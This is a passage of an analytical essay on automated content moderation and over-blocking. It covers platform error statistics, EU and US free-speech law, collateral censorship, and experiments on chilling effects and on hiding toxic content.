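The No Kings coalition, an American protest movement, held a national day of action on 17 October to encourage early voting. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m., when events were at their height. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but its administrators could not get into it for several hours. Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, first said that the account had posted, shared or commented at an unusually high rate. The next day he said that network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

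On 10 October, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts, and cited automatic translations that had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors, but electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined that explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

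Meta also blamed its automated systems for taking down the page of a candidate for the US Senate in Florida.

In a statement on 20 October, the Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta had over-enforced its fraud policies against Lula's advertising accounts and that a team of experts should have looked at the problem. It asked why No Kings was not in Meta's cross-check programme, which guarantees important accounts a human review before a serious penalty. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board had called on Meta to publish measures of its election work, and it said that the company still publishes only totals, such as the number of accounts removed.

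Systems that detect fraud or hacking rely more on how an account behaves than on what it posts, but they can still silence political speech. A protest movement is likely to post most on the day of its protest, so a system that treats a burst of activity as suspicious would be most likely to suspend its account then. Improving a toxicity filter, for example so that it no longer reacts to the word "gay", would not fix this problem.

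The cases also show that a count of removed posts doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Meta's precision figure covers content, so it may not include suspended accounts. If it did include the No Kings suspension, that would count the same as a wrongly deleted joke. A 90-minute suspension might not matter much to most users, but No Kings was suspended in the middle of the event the account existed to promote.

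### What appeals in Europe can show

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms had reversed 30 percent of them, nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of all moderation decisions were based on the platforms' own terms rather than on claims that content was illegal.

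Fifty million reversals is a large number, but the 30 percent reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, and people are more likely to appeal when they believe they did nothing wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If users appeal 60 of the mistaken removals and 140 of the other 900, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 30 percent of the decisions it reviews. Yet 90 percent of its removals were correct, about the precision Meta reports.

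Reversals can also undercount mistakes, because many people never appeal. Some don't know they can, and others decide that a single comment isn't worth the trouble. The eight largest social networks reported 630 million moderation actions in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), so most decisions probably go unchallenged.

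Users can appeal a platform's decision to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions it made between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own rules, so its definition of a mistake is close to the one used here. Its decisions do not bind the platforms. The table shows how often the centre disagreed with platforms after looking at the content.

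| Policy | Platform removed the content | Platform left the content up |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 overturned (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 overturned (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 overturned (43%) | 29 of 79 overturned (37%) |
| All policies | 52% overturned | 63% overturned |

Complaints about content left up are even less of a random sample than ordinary appeals. Campaign groups sent in many of them, partly to collect cases that demonstrate a wider problem. Three groups that focus on hate speech accounted for more than 1,000 of the cases the centre reviewed. The 70 percent therefore means that platforms were often wrong about the posts these groups and other users chose to challenge, not that they leave up 70 percent of hate speech.

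The platforms also affected which cases the centre could judge. In about two thirds of its decisions on removed content, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre found for the user by default. The table excludes those decisions. The remaining sample is skewed if platforms found some kinds of content easier to supply, or preferred to send cases they expected to win.

Even so, the figures confirm that the same platforms remove permitted posts and leave up hateful ones, as the audit by Hartmann and colleagues found for commercial classifiers. They also suggest that platforms do not correct every clear mistake themselves. The centre found no breach of the platform's own rules in nearly half of the 77 removals for hate speech that it examined, though with so few cases that share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

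### Accuracy figures that say very little

European law also requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures for the second half of 2025, including recall, which is the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
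| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a filter when abuse is rare. YouTube reported that its system was right 99 percent of the time while catching hardly any of the rule-breaking content, and a filter that never removed anything would be about as accurate.

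Facebook's figures suggest that under-blocking is much more common on the platform than over-blocking. For every 100 posts that broke the rules, its systems would have caught 52 and missed 48, while wrongly removing about two acceptable posts. Its precision is also higher in Europe than worldwide, where it is about 90 percent. The worldwide figure includes removals by human reviewers, which may explain some of the difference.

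I would be wrong to lean heavily on any of these numbers, since the platforms measured themselves and their records often conflict.

 

Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but classed none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X said it made nearly all of its decisions without automation, even though they came almost immediately after people posted.

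The law requires platforms to break these figures down by official EU language, and several of the eight did not. Arabic is not an EU language, so even full compliance would leave it out. The best-known figure for Arabic comes from internal Facebook documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. They reportedly showed that the company's systems for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. The figure is old, concerns terrorism rather than toxicity, and most likely describes the share of removals that were wrong, not the share of all Arabic posts that Facebook deleted. But it shows how much the error rate for one language and one policy can differ from a company's average.

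### Which subjects the mistakes fall on

Meta reports combined figures for removals, precision and false positives across its policies on its *Cross-Policy Data* page, and spam makes up a large part of what the company removes. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam and acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content. If all 3.4 million of the hateful-content decisions had been mistakes, the combined precision for the two categories would have been less than one percentage point lower than if all of them had been correct.

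A precision figure for hateful content alone would be more useful, but it would still combine slurs with sermons and arguments about immigration. To test premise 3, that false positives are concentrated in posts about contested subjects, researchers would need to sample acceptable posts on each subject and measure what share the platform removed. Outsiders can rarely do this because they cannot see removed posts.

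Meta could fill part of the gap with figures it already has. According to its *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company measures precision separately for different kinds of harm, because applying the spam figure to violence and incitement would be misleading. It then adds up the mistakes into one total for each platform.

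## Whether over-blocking violates free speech

Premise 5 is that a filter harms free speech when it blocks acceptable speech. People who say this may mean that the filter breaks the law, that it censors people in a moral sense, or that it makes public debate worse. One of these can be true without the others. A news site that deletes the comment "I am a gay man and I go to church" breaks no American law and hardly affects the national debate, but the commenter can still reasonably feel wronged.

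### What American law protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits Congress and state governments from restricting freedom of speech. It does not bind private websites, so a user can't invoke it against a site that deletes a polite comment. The amendment may even protect the site. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that it can cover a private owner's editorial discretion over a forum for other people's speech.

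In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting what large platforms could remove. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida required platforms to apply their rules consistently and barred them from banning political candidates. Fortune (2024) quoted Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who said there was "a dangerous movement by social media companies to silence conservative viewpoints and ideas."

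NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. In the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform creates its own expression when it selects and ranks other people's posts for its main feed. She compared this to the Court's earlier rulings that a newspaper need not print politicians' replies and that parade organisers need not admit a group whose message they reject. She wrote that the same principle applies even though platforms accept nearly everything people post, and that a state may not override private speakers to correct the mix of viewpoints, as Texas wanted to do.

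The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered how the laws affected services other than feeds, such as direct messaging. Justice Samuel Alito called the passages about feeds "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the majority as treating a platform's choices as expression only when they enforce its own content guidelines, which is a fairly narrow class. But removing comments for toxicity usually enforces such guidelines, so even this reading covers most filters.

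The EFF, a digital-rights group, expects courts to apply the same rule when people sue a platform for removing their posts. Section 230, a federal law, also shields sites that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. Over-blocking by a private site is therefore very rarely illegal in the United States, and a state can't order the site to restore a comment just to balance the debate.

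This reasoning still fits over-blocking awkwardly, because *Moody* protects a platform's choice to exclude a message, and an over-blocked comment is one that the platform's own rules allowed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion (US Supreme Court, 2024) raises a related problem. She wrote that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts that support a certain candidate, even if they write an algorithm to find the posts and it does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who ask an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content. If an LLM decides what is hateful, it is unclear whether any human being has chosen to exclude a particular view.

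Legal commentators disagree. *Machine Manipulation* argues that a platform gives up control when it delegates editing to AI and so deserves less protection. Barthold, in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, calls Barrett's opinion "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, agrees with the majority that platforms have the same power over their curated feeds as newspapers do over their pages, but lists Barrett's examples as possible exceptions.

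Meta's use of LLMs to apply a long policy written by people resembles the case Barrett considered protected. A site that asks a model only whether a comment is "toxic" is closer to the case she considered doubtful. If a court denied that site First Amendment protection, legislators would have more freedom to regulate it, but its users would not gain a constitutional right to post there.

### When the government is involved

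The First Amendment applies when the government runs the comment section. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court considered when officials who delete comments or block people on social media are acting for the state. Later that year, a federal appeals court ruled against the National Institutes of Health, a government research agency that had used a word list to hide comments on its social media pages, though a private laboratory could have used the same list legally. The list included "cruel" and "torture", and the agency defended it as a way to remove off-topic comments. But many of the agency's posts were about animal research, so the list hid relevant criticism by animal-rights campaigners.

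Officials can also pressure private platforms to remove speech, a practice that AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett* calls "jawboning". In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs claimed that the government had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court found that they had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

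People across the political spectrum worry about over-removal, but they often want opposite remedies. Donald Trump condemned the platforms' "selective censorship" in a 2020 executive order, and according to Fortune his lawyers later urged the Supreme Court to uphold Florida's law. York and McSherry, writing for the EFF, also object to over-removal. But the EFF welcomed the rule in *Moody* that stops states from dictating what platforms carry, and asks instead for transparency, accountability and due process in automated moderation.

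The second Trump administration went further and treated work on moderation as grounds for keeping people out of the country. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor protected speech in the United States. In December, an internal cable told consular staff to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use, and to try to have anyone who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or trust and safety declared ineligible. Rubio also barred five people that month, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that criticised Meta's looser rules; and two people who worked for HateAid, a German organisation that helps targets of online abuse get it removed.

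A coalition of researchers sued over the policy, and Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended it on 14 July 2026 in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it burdened only one side of a debate and posed no threat to foreigners who called for less moderation. He wrote that the government could legitimately act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in America, but that it had not linked the private researchers and campaigners to any such power.

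Boasberg's ruling is preliminary and does not settle any individual's visa. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page by the coalition's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists a 4 November order that clarified the suspension's scope in the coalition's favour. Boasberg did not decide whether moderation is censorship. "One person's content moderation, in the end, is another's censorship," he wrote, and the government may not settle that argument by punishing the people on one side.

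### How European law differs

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects free expression mainly against governments, and it lets them restrict speech to protect public safety or other people's rights. But it can oblige a government to protect speakers from private owners. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), campaigners complained that a private shopping centre had stopped them from collecting signatures. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them because they had other ways to reach the public. It added that a government might have to step in if a private ban left people with no effective way to speak.

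Ordinary law gives European users further protection. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could ban speech that German law allows, but that it had to tell users about removals and give them a chance to respond. Because Facebook's terms had not promised either step, the court ordered the company to restore the disputed posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires platforms to apply their rules objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' freedom of expression. A platform that often deleted harmless comments about gay people and did nothing to correct the problem might break that duty, although its American users would have no similar claim.

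European governments also forbid more speech than American ones can. Germany bans Nazi symbols in most settings, and France punishes some defamation of its president and armed forces. So platforms in Europe have more illegal speech to find and more legal reason to be careful when they remove it.

### Why liability leads to over-removal

Collateral censorship happens when a government makes one party liable for what another says, and the liable party silences the speaker to protect itself. A company may remove a comment that it neither dislikes nor thinks illegal, because it would rather lose the comment than risk liability.

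Let p be the probability that a comment is illegal, L the company's expected loss if it leaves up an illegal comment, and W its loss if it removes a lawful one. Removing the comment is cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (L + W)

Suppose L is €99 and W is €1. The company then saves money by removing every comment with more than a 1 percent chance of being illegal. If 100 comments each have a 2 percent chance, it will remove all 100 to get rid of about two illegal ones.

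A platform bears little of the harm from wrongly removing a comment. The author loses the comment and readers lose whatever it had to offer, but few authors will sue or leave the site, and readers don't know what they missed.

The law that critics cite most often is Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which applied from 2018. Alkiviadou (2025) reports in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* that platforms with at least two million German users had 24 hours after a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and a week to remove other unlawful content. The law did not explain how to tell the two apart. Platforms could take longer if the decision depended on checking facts. The maximum fine was €50 million, and the law as first passed set no matching penalty for removing lawful posts.

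Short deadlines make the problem worse, because a company with no time to investigate has to act on its first estimate of p. But NetzDG punished systematic failures, so a single wrong decision to leave a comment up carried little risk. Platforms also did not delete everything people reported. In the first reports the law required, for early 2018, YouTube said it had removed about a quarter of the reported items and Twitter about a tenth.

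The DSA has largely replaced NetzDG, and Alkiviadou criticises it on similar grounds, because it expects platforms to remove illegal content without undue delay. The law is milder than this criticism suggests, because a platform becomes liable for a user's post only if it knows the post is illegal and fails to act promptly. Governments also may not order platforms to monitor everything. The European Commission fined X about $140 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving up speech. According to press reports cited by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the State Department looked for evidence that EU countries were using the DSA to censor speech and found none.

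European human rights law may give websites a stronger reason to filter comments in some cases. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let Estonia hold a news site liable for hateful and threatening comments from its readers. The site had used a word filter and removed the comments the day it received a complaint, about six weeks after they appeared. The damages were only €320, but a cautious publisher could conclude that it should screen comments in advance.

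Liability cannot explain all over-blocking. American platforms make many mistakes under a law that mostly exempts them from liability, and even in the EU they base nearly all their moderation decisions on their own rules. A company might write those rules broadly to avoid liability, but also to please advertisers or users.

### The study of deleted comments

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, published the best-known figures on this subject in *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). Its researchers chose ten large Facebook pages and ten YouTube channels in each of France, Germany and Sweden, half belonging to media outlets and half to politicians or parties. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, software copied the comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones later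 disappeared.

The software collected 1,276,731 comments, of which 43,497 (3.4 percent) disappeared. Legal experts then judged 1,000 deleted comments from each platform in France and Germany, and all of the roughly 800 from each platform in Sweden.

| Pages or channels | Comments deleted | Deleted comments that were lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
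| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The researchers classed between 56 and 83 percent of the deleted comments as "general expressions of opinion", meaning that they were lawful and intelligible, attacked nobody and were not spam. One of these comments denied that there was a climate crisis.

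The last column can't be read as a rate of over-blocking, because the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the author had deleted a comment. One Swedish woman had written about giving birth without an anaesthetic, and she may well have deleted the comment herself because she regretted sharing it with thousands of strangers. Lawful comments can also break a site's rules. A French commenter told someone that they probably had "a shitty life", which is legal but uncivil. The researchers also counted spam as lawful, and it made up 29.5 percent of the deletions on Swedish Facebook pages. Only a quarter of the pages and channels published their own rules, so outsiders often can't judge whether a deleted comment broke them.

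The report suggests that removing lawful speech may be a bigger problem than leaving up illegal speech. But the researchers did not check how many of the remaining comments were illegal, so the two problems cannot be compared. The German Facebook pages lost about 2,060 lawful comments and six illegal ones. If one in 1,000 of the remaining comments was illegal, 350 illegal comments were left up.

The evidence that NetzDG caused the deletions is also mixed. Germany had the highest deletion rate on YouTube, as one would expect if platforms feared fines. But on Facebook, its rate was barely higher than Sweden's and about half of France's, although neither country had NetzDG. The French figures may reflect anger over the police killing of a teenager during the study. The Swedish YouTube channels were smaller and included more alternative media, because several large outlets had closed their comments.

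In *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, Mchangama (2024), who directs the think tank, defends linking the deletions to platforms. He points out that Meta found nearly 95 percent of the hate speech it acted on in early 2024 without waiting for a user's report. But that figure covers only what Meta removed as hate speech, so it doesn't show who deleted an ordinary opinion from a politician's page. Mchangama also accepts that broad house rules, concern for reputation and public pressure could explain the removals. The study does establish that people and platforms delete far more than the law requires, but this is a weaker claim than collateral censorship.

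### Censorship in a moral sense

Masnick (2026) argues in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor protected expression, and that private sites are just deciding what they want to be associated with. This view follows American constitutional law, but many people would also call it censorship if the only bookshop in town refused to stock books by atheists. Whether deleting a post wrongs anyone matters more than whether the deletion is called censorship.

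The classic argument that over-blocking violates free speech is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that silencing an opinion was "robbing the human race", because listeners lose as well as the speaker. They lose the chance to correct an error if the opinion is true, and the clearer understanding that comes from having to answer it if it is false. Often the opinion is partly true, and they lose the part of the truth they lacked. Mill feared social pressure as much as government, so the argument can apply to a private website.

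He also considered whether people should be free to express any opinion as long as they do it temperately, which is roughly the rule a toxicity filter enforces. He objected that people take offence whenever an attack on their views is strong and hard to answer. Claude Haiku tends to flag harmless replies that say "you", which is a small modern example of the same difficulty.

However, deleting a comment does not necessarily suppress the opinion it expresses. If a filter removes one of 500 posts in favour of gay marriage, readers can still find the argument in the other 499. Mill's argument applies with more force when the errors follow a pattern, such as when a filter keeps removing first-hand accounts of racism, because readers may then never learn what the writers could have told them.

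The usual reply appeals to freedom of association. The members of a Catholic forum may want to talk without atheists, and the owner of a gardening site may want no politics at all. Forcing either of them to publish everything would restrict their freedom too, and Mill himself thought people were entitled to choose their company. This argument defends narrow house rules well, but it does much less to excuse over-blocking, where the filter blocks comments that the owner's own rules allow. Freedom of association gives owners the right to use a bad filter, but the filter's mistakes can still do harm, and an owner who knows about them and could easily fix them is open to criticism.

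Another argument is based on the platforms' power. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that much public debate now takes place on a handful of privately owned services. Mistakenly deleting a comment on a small forum does its author little harm, but the same mistake on Facebook can cut someone off from most of the people they wanted to reach. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Clarence Thomas told the lower courts to keep considering whether platforms resemble common carriers, businesses such as railways that have to serve everyone.

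People who lose a comment on one site can usually post it on another, where a different filter may well allow it. But readers don't follow the comment there, and someone who wants to answer a neighbour on Nextdoor gains little from being free to do it on X. The argument from power is therefore strongest where one service holds a particular audience. Even there, it may be a better argument for more competition than for forcing platforms to carry speech. Szóka (2025), in *The First Amendment’s red line between the expressive and commercial realms*, notes that *Moody* reaffirmed that publishers have never been immune from antitrust law.

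Llansó (2020) argues in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem* that filters raise a prior-restraint problem however accurate they are. A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before publication, such as a rule that authors need a licence to print. American courts treat prior restraints by government as worse than punishment afterwards, because the public never sees what the censor stopped. A filter that checks every comment before it appears works in a similar way, because everybody has to pass inspection, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* similarly concludes that even if companies could automate moderation well, it is not clear that they should.

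The comparison has limits. A licensing office could delay a book for weeks and have its printer punished, while a filter passes most comments in a fraction of a second and a site can restore a comment it blocked by mistake. Newspapers have long read letters before printing them, and hardly anyone calls that prior restraint. Llansó's argument is most convincing when a government requires platforms to filter uploads, since the state is then inspecting speech through a private company. When a site chooses its own filter, much depends on whether the commenter finds out, because the site can restore a hidden comment only if somebody knows it is missing.

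### Whether the debate gets worse

A filter can distort debate even if it makes no mistakes. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), which proposes a way to measure such distortion, points out that removing toxic posts leaves the mix of content unchanged only if toxicity is unrelated to what people are discussing, which is very unlikely.

The election posts described earlier show how large the effect could be. Suppose the left and the right each write 100 posts on violent crime and 100 on the economy, and a site removes them at the rates at which software scored such posts as toxic. About 52 left-leaning and 34 right-leaning posts on crime would remain, compared with a combined 182 on the economy. Crime would fall from half of the discussion to about a third, and the right's share of the crime posts would fall from 50 to 40 percent.

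Some of that change might be an improvement. If most of the removed posts were abusive, readers would lose little argument, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* notes that a toxic environment may crowd out constructive debate. But if many of the posts only described a violent crime, removing them would make the discussion less informative and no more civil. The number of removals is the same in both cases, so finding out whether a filter has harmed a debate requires reading what it removed.

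## Whether filters or abuse silence more people

The comments a filter removes don't include those that people decided not to write. Critics of filters worry that people who expect removal keep even permitted opinions to themselves. Defenders reply that abuse also drives people out of discussions, so a site that filters less may end up with less speech. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) report that some theorists of democracy think unrestricted expression can silence minorities. Filters make many of their mistakes on comments by or about the same minorities. If the defenders are right, loosening a filter to help black or gay users could reduce how much those users say overall.

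### Two reasons for staying silent

A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they fear removal or some other penalty. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) defines it more broadly, to include people who write something they don't believe. Abuse silences people because they fear being attacked or are disgusted by the discussion.

Both reasons fit into one simple rule. A person writes a comment if

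V > (r × R) + (a × A) + D

V is the comment's value to its writer. The writer expects removal with probability r and an attack with probability a, and R and A measure how bad each would be for them. D is the writer's distaste for the discussion. A stricter filter raises r and, if it works, lowers a and D.

The table applies the rule to three invented people, with V = 3, R = 10, A = 20 and D = 0.

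| Writer | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| A woman writing about football, whom abusers often attack | r = 2%, a = 20%; cost 4.2; stays silent | r = 10%, a = 5%; cost 2.0; writes |
| A teacher writing about Nazi propaganda, whom the filter often flags | r = 5%, a = 2%; cost 0.9; writes | r = 40%, a = 0.5%; cost 4.1; stays silent |
| A gay man writing about gay rights, who faces both problems | r = 5%, a = 20%; cost 4.5; stays silent | r = 40%, a = 5%; cost 5.0; stays silent |

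One person writes under each filter, so the comment counts would be the same even though the writer is different. The gay man stays silent under both. He would write only if the filter stopped the abuse without mistaking his comments for abuse.

To demonstrate a chilling effect, a researcher would have to show that people wrote fewer permitted comments after a filter removed one, or after they learned that a filter had become stricter. A fall in comments that break the rules is the filter's intended effect. To demonstrate silencing by abuse, a researcher could compare how much people write after receiving abuse with how much similar people write after receiving ordinary replies. A researcher could also hide abuse from a random group of users and see whether they write more.

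### Evidence of a chilling effect

Most research on chilling effects concerns surveillance and legal threats, not filters. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked people how they would react to four hypothetical scenarios. His sample was more than 1,200 American adults, according to Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). Women and younger people were more likely to say they would hold back. Some people said they would do so even if the legal action was against someone else in their social network. These answers are predictions, and people who say they would keep quiet may not do so.

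A field experiment by Festic, Buchi and colleagues comes closer to real behaviour. People in a representative sample became less comfortable sharing opinions online after being made more aware that companies and governments collect their data. The researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between social groups, which fits poorly with Penney's results for women and the young. But they measured comfort, and people who feel uneasy can still post.

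One recent result suggests that people may be less timid than such surveys imply. X stopped showing who had liked a post, which removed a reason to avoid liking controversial posts. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no increase in engagement with posts that could embarrass the people who liked them. But a like is a small act, and the change did not protect people who commented under their own names.

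The most relevant evidence on filters comes from Facebook. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West of comments that Facebook's software had scored for rule-breaking. When Facebook removed a comment and told the commenter, that person became less likely to post similar comments. When it hid the comment without telling anyone, the researchers found no significant effect. The change in behavior after a notice is deterrence if the comment broke a rule, but it would be a chilling effect if the filter was wrong, since people whose harmless comments are removed get the same notice. The result as described doesn't separate the two cases.

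Some people who fear a filter disguise their words instead of staying silent, for example by writing "unalive" for "kill". Levy (2022), commenting on Penney's later theory, stresses that chilling effects produce compliant behaviour as well as silence. Disguised wording is one of the few forms of self-censorship that leaves a record, but it is a poor measure of harm because most readers still understand the message, and people who spread hatred also use coded words to avoid filters.

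The evidence makes it plausible that filters chill permitted speech but doesn't show how much. Penney himself complains in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that there is little systematic evidence on the subject. The experiment by Lee and colleagues on people who witnessed a removal measured their attitudes, not their later posts.

### Evidence that abuse drives people away

Researchers can study abuse more easily, because they can see who received it. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) compared editors' activity before and after a toxic comment with their activity before and after a non-toxic one:

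Effect of toxicity = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after non-toxic − before non-toxic)

The subtraction matters because editors tend to receive comments when they are busy, and their activity would usually fall afterwards anyway. Activity fell significantly after a toxic comment but not after a non-toxic one, and it fell further after more severe comments. Some newcomers left for good after only a few contributions. The formula doesn't rule out every other explanation, because editors who receive toxic comments may still differ from those who don't, for example by being in a worse quarrel.

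On Twitter, abuse often provoked people rather than silencing them. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022) followed the users who started 79,800 conversations for nine weeks. Those who had received toxic replies were more likely than the others to keep taking part and to post toxic replies themselves. Targets with verified accounts, which at the time mostly belonged to public figures and journalists, were less likely to do either.

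A target can reply more often without more people taking part. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that fewer users took part, relative to the length of the conversation, after a toxic reply than after a non-toxic one. Bystanders may have left, or two people may have argued at length while everyone else behaved as usual.

Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, could also study silent members. They recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Only 331 wrote anything. Each week, the researchers surveyed members, including those who read but never wrote, about what they thought of the discussion.

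Members who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, those who saw more toxicity wrote more. A toxic discussion may therefore lose its more sensitive members and keep those who enjoy a fight or feel they have to answer, so the total number of comments could stay the same or even rise. This part of the study is correlational, and people who dislike political argument might both judge it harshly and keep quiet.

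Oswald and colleagues also tried to change who took part. In two communities, they reminded members to be civil and turned on Reddit's built-in filter for spam and unwanted posts. These measures did not narrow the gap between silent and active members, but paying people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment did. The discussions were already mild, so the reminders had little abuse to prevent.

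Fear of other users can keep people quiet even without abuse. Magu and Kumar interviewed 20 Reddit users about gun policy for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024). The users hesitated to contradict a group because its members might downvote their comments. Some found it freeing to write under a false name, while others feared reprisals from people who didn't have to face them. The users thought moderation could help, but a toxicity filter doesn't prevent downvotes.

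Rules against abuse may also encourage speech. Penney's survey, which again asked about a hypothetical law, suggested that a law against cyberbullying might make women more willing to share things online. If so, the same women could be both more easily chilled by surveillance and more willing to speak under a rule that protects them.

### Hiding the abuse

If abuse keeps many people quiet, hiding it should make them write more. Two trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 members, tested this. In the first, in 2022, the software hid an offensive comment only after another member had reported it. By then most people had already seen it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12 percent. In the second, which began in November 2023, Perspective scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and the software hid anything that scored 0.70 or above from half the members. Among those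 members, views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent.

Members didn't visit, post or comment more in either trial, and they didn't write fewer offensive comments. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that secretly hiding offensive material reduces how much of it people see without changing how they behave. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

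The second trial was a weaker test than the 95 percent figure makes it sound. Among members who saw everything, only about one in 1,700 post views and one in 400 comment views were of offensive content. Removing so little abuse was unlikely to have a large effect on the average member. The reported averages are also consistent with a rise or fall of roughly 10 percent in commenting. The result might be different on a site where abuse is common, or among the people it targets.

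*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed far more. The researchers recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of them for six weeks. The extension used the open classifier Detoxify with a low threshold of 0.3, and hid about 7 percent of what that half would have seen.

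| What the researchers measured | Effect of hiding toxic text |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | Down 9 percent |
| Time on other social and messaging sites | Up 22 percent |
| Reactions and posts on Facebook | Down 10 percent, on weak evidence |
| Reactions, posts and reposts on Twitter's website | No clear change |
| Tweets sent from phones | Down by 0.9 a day, from an average of 2.8 |
| Toxicity of people's own posts | Down 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter |

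The figure for tweets from phones, where the extension hid nothing, covers only some of the days. Still, nothing in the table suggests that people who had been afraid to speak did so once abuse was hidden. If anything, the extension's users took part a little less and wrote more politely.

Less activity does not necessarily leave people worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. Profanity did not have this effect. People may be drawn to arguments they would rather not have seen.

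The extension experiment also offers some evidence on whether filtering distorts debate. A language model sorted what people saw into 26 topics, and the only significant changes were in the shares for personal finance and for films and television, not politics. But the topics were very broad. A filter could remove half of gay people's comments about marriage law without much changing the share for "law, government, and politics".

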